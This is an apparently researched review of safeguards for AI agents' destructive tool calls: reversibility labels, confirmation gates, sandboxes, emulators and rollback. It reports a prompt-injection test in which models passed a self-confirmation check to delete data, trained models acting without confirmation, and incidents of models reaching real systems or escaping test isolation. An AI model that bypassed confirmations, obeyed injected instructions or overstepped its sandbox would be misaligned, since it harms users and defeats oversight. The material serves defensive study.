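Waghmare and Sufi wrote records for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Each record starts with the class of the tool's broadest effect, and rules can lower that class for particular arguments. For example, a file-editing tool gets a lower class when the agent asks only for a preview. The first matching rule applies, and a missing or unexpected argument leaves the class unchanged.

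A rule should recognise a specific harmless form, not just check that nothing looks dangerous. A database query that begins with SELECT usually only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. For delete_extra, the base class could be R4, with a lower class only when the argument is explicitly false. This handles the difficulty MCP's hints have with arguments, if whoever writes the rule knows what the argument does.

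A tool with no record and no trusted annotations is R4. For sync_folders, the accompanying gate would therefore ask a person, as it does by default for R2 and above. If the server is trusted, the classifier converts its hints instead:

- Read-only tools become R0.
- Other tools that deal with the outside world become R4.
- The rest become R1 if they are non-destructive and R3 if they are destructive.

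A copying tool would then be R1 and a mirroring tool R3. For an archive without a backup, R3 is too low.

Waghmare and Sufi could compare the converted hints with their own records for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. The hints gave the stricter class for 85 tools, 81 of them because of the second rule above, which puts every tool that can change things and deals with the outside world into R4. Errors in the other direction matter more for safety. Of the 98 tools that the records put in R4, the hints gave 25 a lower class, and 14 of those were classed low enough that the gate would not have required anyone's approval.

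All this assumes the records are correct, but they may be wrong too. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI help. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools and classified 148. Only 75 of those classes matched the record, and 67 were higher. This comparison doesn't measure independent agreement, because for 139 tools Sufi approved ratings that an AI had proposed. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, and these are probably harder to classify than tools that only read.

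The disagreement was greatest about exact restoration. In the sample, 31 tools had R1 records, but the review put only two tools in that class. Some differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might notice a change, or who could carry out the recovery. Those facts depend on where the tool runs, so its developer may not know them either. In Waghmare and Sufi's own tests, the documented undo for one R1 tool did not always restore everything.

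Finer classes would not have reduced the number of questions to the user in the 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks to which Waghmare and Sufi applied their gate. The gate would have prompted the user 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that distinguishes only reading from writing. In runs with attacks, the gate caught all 29 of the harmful actions that the researchers could identify, while the simple rule caught 18. The gate caught the other 11 because it treats web reads as a way for data to leak, so they are not evidence that the finer classes help.

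### Searching for a way back

A label can be right about a tool and wrong about the current situation. A booking may be refundable until Friday, for instance. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a gate that looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed one, given the current state of the database. A person first writes down, for every tool that changes something, how its effects can be reversed. POLAR then scores each step of the undo sequence:

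| What the entry for the tool contains | Score |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse | w |
| An inverse that works only under some condition | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| A compensation that loses something, such as a fee | w × (1 − loss) |
| An irreversible or external effect | 0 |

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the entry. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks any call that scores below 0.80 or has no complete undo sequence.

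Suppose a cancellation has w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.1. Its score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the agent may make the booking. With a loss of 0.2, the score falls to 0.76 and the gate blocks the booking. If the agent's plan also sends an email to a stranger, the score is 0 however small the cancellation's loss is. POLAR doesn't run the undo sequence, so a high score reflects what the person wrote and doesn't prove that the sequence would work.

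The researchers tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, but the two with the highest initial scores did worse. On shop tasks, five of the six models scored lower. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges because they have external effects, although these can be what a customer wants.

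It is also unclear whether the search for an inverse helped. None of the airline tools had an exact inverse, so a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses blocked almost every change. With one of the models, that version gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. POLAR's advantage on airline tasks may therefore have come simply from making fewer changes. Task scores also don't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

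POLAR would block sync_folders because nobody has written an entry for it. To write one, a person would have to find out whether the tool mirrors and whether deleted files could be restored. This work is reasonable for a tool a company uses every day, but someone has to do it before the agent's first call.

### Labels computed from the code

A program could also derive the label from what a tool's code can do. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for running agents written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. In L3M, a tool can affect the world only through a fixed list of effect classes, such as writing files or sending network requests. Code that bypasses the list doesn't compile, so the system can determine which kinds of effect a tool can have without relying on its developer's description.

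Each effect class has a rating for how far L3M can undo it, and a tool gets the rating of its least reversible class. If a tool claims to be more reversible than that, the whole system refuses to start. The rating determines one of four tiers:

| Tier | Rating |
|---|---|
| Jail | Changes nothing |
| Tame | L3M can restore what was there |
| Feral | L3M can restore the agent's own state, but others may have seen the change |
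| Wild | Irreversible |

A tool also counts as tame, whatever its rating, if permissions limit the reach of every effect class it uses. For example, a Git push, which sends changes to another server, is tame when the agent's permission names that server, even though L3M can't undo the push. "Tame" therefore means that an effect is either reversible or confined to a destination that a person approved.

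By default, the agent may make tame calls freely. A second language model reviews every call that is neither reversible nor confined in this way. If the reviewer considers a call wild, the agent can defend it, switch to a safer way of doing the work, or drop it. A person decides only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree.

If a developer wrote sync_folders as an L3M file tool, its tier would be tame whether it copied or mirrored. That would be acceptable because L3M saves the old contents of every file before a file tool changes it, so the team could get the old reports back as long as the saved copies exist.

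The result is different if sync_folders runs on someone else's server and the agent reaches it through an L3M tool that only sends network requests to approved hosts. That tool is also tame, but the tier covers where the request goes, not what the server does with it. The server could delete part of the archive, and L3M would have no saved copies. Computed labels are more reliable than declared ones, but only for effects that pass through the system that computes them.

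### Trained caution and unseen tools

An agent could also read the labels itself and ask the user before making a destructive call. Kovalenko and Redchych tested whether training can teach a model to do this. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on simulated office tasks in which the agent proposes every destructive action and waits for the user to agree. They then gave it online shop tasks with 17 tools that shared no names or arguments with the office tools.

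On 498 office tasks, the untrained model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation, and an early trained version made none. The 547 shop tasks gave a very different result:

| Training | Destructive calls without confirmation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 74.4% |
| Office tasks and public examples | 24 | 82.6% |
| The same, with effects stated in the tool descriptions | 19 | 83.9% |
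| The same as the second row, with examples of declining unsuitable tools | 64 | 73.9% |

Training made the model better at shopping, but it also more than tripled how often the model paid, cancelled or gave refunds without asking.

For the third version, the researchers wrote each tool's effect into its description and renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated examples, so that the model could not rely on names alone. The share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Every label in this test was correct, but unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, too small a drop to rule out chance.

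The last version learned to decline when no available tool suited the request. It became better at deciding whether to call a tool, but this apparently made it less likely to ask first. Three other small models showed the same pattern after training on office tasks: their unconfirmed calls in the shop rose from one or two to between 6 and 45. Larger models may make better use of labels.

### From a label to a human decision

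Labels could also prompt the software around the agent to involve a person. The user's application can ask the user before it forwards a call, or the server can send back a question for the application to show the user. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of applications and servers to find out how often each happens.

Based on a sample of 1,000 code repositories from the MCP registry, an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). About 70% of destructive tools have neither a confirmation nor a label marking them as destructive, and another 20% have only the label. In 8.9%, there is a check that the language model can pass by itself, for example by adding confirm=true to the call. Fewer than 1% are designed to ask a person, and some of those run anyway if the application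 can't show the question.

A check that the model can pass by itself offers little protection. In one test, a tool's output contained a hidden instruction to delete a second note. The instruction didn't mention the confirmation argument, but in 127 of 169 attempts to follow it, the models supplied confirm=true themselves and deleted the note.

By default, 16 of 25 popular open-source applications and all 16 toolkits for building agents had no approval step. In 39 of these 41 products, destructiveHint made no difference because the product either asked for approval regardless of the hint or never asked. Only Codex CLI, a coding agent, used the hint to decide whether to ask. So even a correct warning on sync_folders would usually not reach anyone.

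Yao and colleagues then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications and calculated what would happen under the present defaults and under three possible changes:

| Rule | Destructive tool runs without enforced approval | Server refuses | User gets a question about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application shows the server's questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
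| Every application asks unless the label is read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered the server | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The percentages are shares of tool-application pairs, not of actual calls. An automatic search had flagged the "harmless" tools in the last column as possibly destructive, but they turned out not to be.

Showing users the servers' confirmation requests would help little because so few servers send any. If every server required a response, most destructive tools would stop working, since most applications can't relay the request to the user. Asking the user for confirmation by default works much better, and it doesn't depend on the server, because a tool without labels is treated as destructive.

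The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that their servers had labelled as read-only or non-destructive. Applications could catch some of them by skipping the question only for tools labelled read-only, or only for servers they have reason to trust, but then they would ask even more often, and users would already be asked about more than four out of five harmless tools. Yao and colleagues counted only whether a question appears, and a person who has approved many harmless calls may well approve a destructive one out of habit.

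The figures depend on which products and tools are counted. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, based on their documentation, the share without approval under present defaults fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. Their automatic search had also missed most of the destructive tools. With those included, asking by default would leave at least 10.6% of pairs across all 41 products without approval, still far below the present 77.3%.

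A question helps the user more when it shows what the call will do. Under the July 2026 specification, a server may answer a call with a request for further input before it completes the action. A well-designed mirroring tool could use this request to list the files it is about to delete. With the present sync_folders, the user would see only the tool's name, its one-sentence description and the names of the two folders. But the user may know that the archive contains the only copies of the old reports, which is reason enough to refuse the call until the agent has tried the tool on something else.

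## Running trial calls where their effects can be contained

A team can let an agent try sync_folders without knowing whether it copies or mirrors, as long as the tool can reach only files that nobody needs. The agent then doesn't have to predict the damage, because the surroundings limit it. There are several ways to do this, and each leaves some effects uncontained:

| Method | What it contains | What can escape or go wrong |
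|---|---|---|
| Resettable sandbox | Changes to test files and test accounts | Effects on anything the sandbox can still reach |
| Emulated tool | Everything, since the real tool never runs | The emulator may predict the wrong effects |
| Dry run | All changes, if the tool respects the option | Any change that the preview itself makes |
| Restricted credentials | Changes that the account has no right to make | Permitted changes, and copies of whatever the account can read |
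| Snapshot | Changes to the saved data | Messages, payments, and other people's later work |
| Effects held for approval | Changes that the agent's software can store until someone decides | Changes that happen on the tool's own server |

### Probing tools in a sandbox

A resettable sandbox returns to its starting state after each trial. The method in *Lightweight Tool Probing* makes all its trial calls in such a sandbox before the agent receives any task:

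1. The model reads the documentation and chooses what to find out, such as what a tool requires beforehand, what it changes and how to recover from an error. It then makes trial calls in 80 episodes, each starting from a fresh sandbox.
2. Software stores every call with its exact response in a bank, and freezes the bank before the first task.
3. At each step of a task, software retrieves up to three short responses that fit the situation, with a warning that their values come from the sandbox.
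4. The agent makes its own calls to obtain identifiers such as file handles, because those from the sandbox won't work elsewhere.

The researchers tested this on 800 tasks from BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 41.75% of them without the bank and 49.75% with it, using 9% more tokens in total. The bank turned 121 failures into successes and 58 successes into failures. In three further pairs of runs with a new bank, the average gain was 6.3 points. EasyTool, which condenses the tools' documentation instead of probing them, reached 48.38%. Its difference from the bank's score could be chance, but it used twice as many tokens as the agent with neither method.

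Covering many tools seems to matter more than asking clever questions. Calling functions at random, without any goals, kept 83% of the gain. With only 40 episodes, the agent solved 41% of tasks when the probes covered all eight groups of tools and 38% when they covered four. Nobody should allow an agent to try everything at random on a live system, so the method depends heavily on its sandbox.

It assumes that this sandbox already exists. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but if sync_folders runs on another company's server, the team needs a test account or a second copy of the server, and the company may offer neither.

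The bank also passes on only what tools return, which may leave out some of their effects. If sync_folders deleted a dummy file and returned "Sync complete", the agent would later see only "Sync complete". The model writes a short description of the effects it observed, but the software uses that only to search the bank. To pass on the deletion, the bank would also need a comparison of the target folder before and after the trial.

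### Emulated tools

If there is no sandbox, a language model can emulate the tool. Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced an early emulator, ToolEmu, in 2023. The model writes the response a tool might give, and researchers look for risky behaviour by the agent. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the emulated effects are the model's predictions, not the results of running the tool's code.

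Many later emulators are mainly used to train agents. *GTM* (2025) presents a general simulator that avoids the delay of calling real services during training. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (2026) uses a small model that returns a result and a score for how well the call serves the user's intent. An agent trained this way can learn to avoid a harmful side effect only if the simulator produces it.

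*Gecko* (2026) comes closer to a trial call, because its agent tries its calls on emulated tools and improves them before using the real ones. In one test, a language model judged from the tools' responses whether a task had succeeded. It recognised 96.7% of successes from real responses and 91.3% from emulated ones. For failures, the figure was 87.5% with either. Emulation therefore seems good enough for finding mistakes in a plan, but the test didn't measure whether emulation reveals hidden effects.

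In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models predict the effects of tool calls. They gave seven models the environment's complete state, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the tool's response and the resulting changes to the state. The 400 calls came from 167 simulated environments.

| Number of recorded changes | Resulting state predicted correctly (lowest and highest of seven models) |
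|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| 1 or 2 | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

When the predicted state was wrong for calls with three or more changes, four of the models still produced exactly the right response text in 50–64% of cases. In those cases, an agent practising with such an emulator would see no sign of the error.

The scoring was strict, since one unpredictable timestamp could make a whole state count as wrong, and the models answered without extended reasoning. Better models will probably score higher. But the tested models could read the tool's code, while an emulator of sync_folders would have only its one-sentence description, so, like the agent, it would have to guess whether the tool deletes files.

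Observing the real tool makes an emulator more faithful. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares emulated and real versions of 14 tools from the office platform Lark. Emulators built from documentation alone gave generic error messages. Those built after exploring the real tools reproduced the server's error codes, and their responses were roughly three times as similar to the real ones. Such an emulator helps later users of a tool, but someone has to call the real tool first to build it.

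### Running a command before approving it

Software can also run the real code and decide afterwards whether to keep its effects. Wu and colleagues do this for shell commands, the text commands that coding agents use to run programs. Their system, Caper, works as follows:

1. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files and no network connection.
2. It runs the command there and records which files the command changes, which sensitive files it reads and where it tries to connect. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
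3. A separate language model, the approver, compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the approver allows the command, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

One of their tests closely resembles the case of the two servers that both offer sync_folders. In 102 tasks, the user asks for something harmless, such as a deployment, but the tool that does it also deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but harmless tool code.

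| What the approver sees | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicted effects prevented about as much harm as observed ones, with a difference of four tasks, but only observed effects let the approver allow the harmless tools. A gate that decides before a call runs has to treat identical-looking tools alike. Caper avoids this by running the call where a snapshot can reverse it. If sync_folders were a program on the agent's own machine, Caper could run it on a copy of the archive, and the report would list the deleted files before any were deleted from the original.

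Who judges the effects also matters. A rival system, YoloFS, shows the agent its own file changes and leaves the agent to undo them, although a person can still review them at the end. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Harm occurred in 33 of the other 36 tasks, and in 35.3% of all 102.

On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 coding tasks that includes leaked credentials, the harm rate fell from 19.7% without approval to 6.7% with Caper. The approver added about three seconds per command, and the sandbox added half a second to each allowed command. With YoloFS, the harm rate was 21.2%, about the same as without approval. Wu and colleagues point out that undoing file changes can't recall a credential that has already left the machine.

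Caper has the same difficulty with anything that leaves the container, so it turns the network off. If sync_folders runs on a remote server, the call fails safely, but the approver learns nothing about the server. Wu and colleagues suggest a proxy that records outgoing requests and answers them with placeholders. The approver would then learn that the tool sends two folder names to a server, but not what the server does with them.

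### Holding effects until the end of a task

Judging each command separately can miss harm that several commands cause together. *Cordon* (2026) presents a system that collects the pending effects of a whole task and checks them before any irreversible step. According to the paper, an early check can prevent damage but has little evidence of what a call does, while a late check has more evidence but may come after the damage. Holding effects back makes that evidence available before the damage occurs, provided the effects can be delayed. The agent's software can hold an email in a queue, but it can't hold back an offer in a negotiation, because the agent needs the other side's answer to continue.

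An approval can also become outdated while an effect is waiting to be committed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an agent processing an invoice from a vendor that the company blocklists after approving the update. It proposes that the application state in advance which changes an operation may leave behind. Software then stages the operation, compares the actual changes with that statement, and commits them only if they match and the approval is still valid and unused.

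For sync_folders, the statement could be "adds files to the archive and removes none". A mirroring tool would fail the comparison, so nobody would need to know beforehand how the tool works. But the software must first observe or block every way the tool could make a lasting change, and it can't do that inside someone else's server.

Some services offer their own ways to delay an effect. Trofimov and Novikov recommend quotes, which give a price without booking anything, and holds, which reserve something and then expire. In their example, quotes would have shown that the trip was over budget before the agent bought the non-refundable flight. Similarly, a dry run previews file changes without making them. The operator relies on the service to implement each of these options correctly. A hold can also affect others while it lasts, for instance by keeping the last hotel room from another guest.

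### When a restored snapshot erases other people's work

Caper can safely restore its snapshot because only the agent works in the container. A shared archive is different. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by making an edit as the agent, adding a later edit by someone else in some cases, and then undoing the agent's edit in three ways:

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file | Merge the versions |
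|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit too | Changes nothing | Undoes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit too | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |

The results were the same for all four kinds of text file tested. When a method changed nothing, it left the conflict for a person to resolve.

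They found similar problems with databases and with Git, a system that records successive versions of files. In SQLite, a database program, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action deleted the table along with the new row. The database then looked as it had at the start, so comparing it with the snapshot would have shown a perfect recovery.

In Git, the documented way to undo the agent's commit (a saved version) removes whichever commit is latest on the branch. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. This was repairable because the colleague's file was still on the disk. Checking first whether the branch had changed prevented the mistake.

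Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular weaknesses, and the edits were never simultaneous. The experiments therefore show how recovery can fail but not how often it does. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors. They call rollback "the rarest capability" in their table of contents.

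Suppose the team backs up the archive at 10:00, the agent tries sync_folders at 10:02, and a colleague saves a contract to the archive at 10:05. If someone notices the missing reports at 10:10 and restores the whole backup, the contract disappears. The team can keep the contract by restoring only the files that the tool deleted. To tell the tool's changes from the colleague's, the team needs the agent to list the archive's files immediately before and after the trial.

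### Tools on someone else's server

A team usually can't take a snapshot of another company's server or hold back what happens inside it. From the outside, the tool is a black box that receives a request and may return a response. Trofimov and Novikov keep a history of what happens in the world separate from what the agent's software observes, and use it to define eight anomalies. Four of them are especially relevant to trial calls:

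| Anomaly | Example in a trial | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | A test payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent pays again | An identifier by which the server recognises a repeated request |
| Residue | The agent abandons a trial but can't cancel its test booking | An expiring hold or a reliable cancellation |
| Premature effect | The agent tries out a letter tool by sending a job offer that the manager later rejects | Holding the letter until the manager approves |
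| Phantom compensation | The agent withdraws a test order after the supplier has bought materials for it | Keeping the order hidden from the supplier |

In the last case, the supplier still has the materials even though the cancellation works. Trofimov and Novikov compared six agent systems and found that none controls such reactions.

They also set out what no software can guarantee if it can only call tools and read the responses:

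- After an ambiguous response, such as a timeout, it can't settle the task safely unless the tool offers a way to establish what happened. Trying again may duplicate the payment, and assuming success may leave it unpaid. A refund may return money that never arrived, while giving up may leave a payment in place. Waiting avoids all four errors but leaves the task unfinished.
- If two agents make irreversible changes whose order matters, it has no general way to repair a conflict afterwards.
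- It can't undo what an outsider did in response to an effect.
- It can't make irreversible effects at several services happen either all together or not at all, because a crash may come between them.

Trofimov and Novikov derive these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to later work. Researchers who study databases and unreliable networks have long known about the problems with ambiguous responses and with effects at several services. For a single trial call, the ambiguous response and the outsider's reaction matter most. The server's owner can resolve the ambiguity by providing a status check. The agent's operator can often avoid an outsider's reaction by choosing who receives the effect, for example by sending test messages to the team's own address.

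Restricting the account that a remote tool uses can protect the archive from changes. But if the account can read the archive, the tool can still copy confidential reports to its own server, and a backup can't undo that. For a first trial, the account should have no access to the archive.

### A tool that changes after the trial

A tool that was harmless in a trial on scratch folders may still behave differently on the archive because of a setting or an update, or because it was maliciously designed to. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that seem normal while an agent explores them and cause harm only when the final call has a particular combination of arguments. Its 1,970 test episodes include matched safe ones. In each, the agent probes a tool three times, and a defence then decides whether to allow the final call.

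In a separate experiment, they varied the number of probes. GPT-5.4 judged 170 episodes, half of them harmful, from the record of the probes alone:

| Rounds of probing | Harmful calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 56% | 29% |
| 6 | 89% | 27% |

The paper gives only combined scores for six rounds, so the last row is calculated from them. More probing helped, but even six rounds, the best setting tested, let through about one in ten harmful calls, and more than a quarter of harmless calls were blocked.

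Yan and colleagues also trained models to judge the final call from a structured summary of the probes and the call's arguments. The best model let through 4.2% of harmful calls and blocked 5.0% of harmless ones. On unfamiliar kinds of tools, it let through 2.4% of harmful calls but blocked 25.5% of harmless ones.

These defences depend on the tool producing detectable errors during the trial. In one published example, two of the three probes had already returned data with a checksum mismatch, a sign that the content wasn't what the agent expected. If a tool produced no such errors until the final call, no number of probes would reveal the problem.

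An operator can narrow the gap between a trial and the real call by rehearsing the exact call on a full copy of the archive, since a trial with different arguments may not trigger the harmful behavior. Caper narrows the gap further by running a command once and keeping the result if it is approved, so the approver judges the same run that takes effect. Wu and colleagues warn that a tool could still detect the sandbox or delay its harm until after approval.

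### A sandbox that isn't isolated

Sandboxes sometimes fail. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

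The models in these hacking exercises were trying to break into something, unlike an agent testing a file tool, but the isolation error could happen in either setting. Anthropic also found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. One model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it carried on. An agent's own judgement is therefore a poor check on whether its sandbox is sealed, and an agent that believes it is in a sandbox may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

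An agent's own actions can also break its isolation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's July disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

Before a trial of sync_folders, separate software should confirm that the sandbox can't connect to the live file server. The sandbox should also contain no working passwords for that server, so that a connection left open by mistake doesn't give the tool access to the archive.
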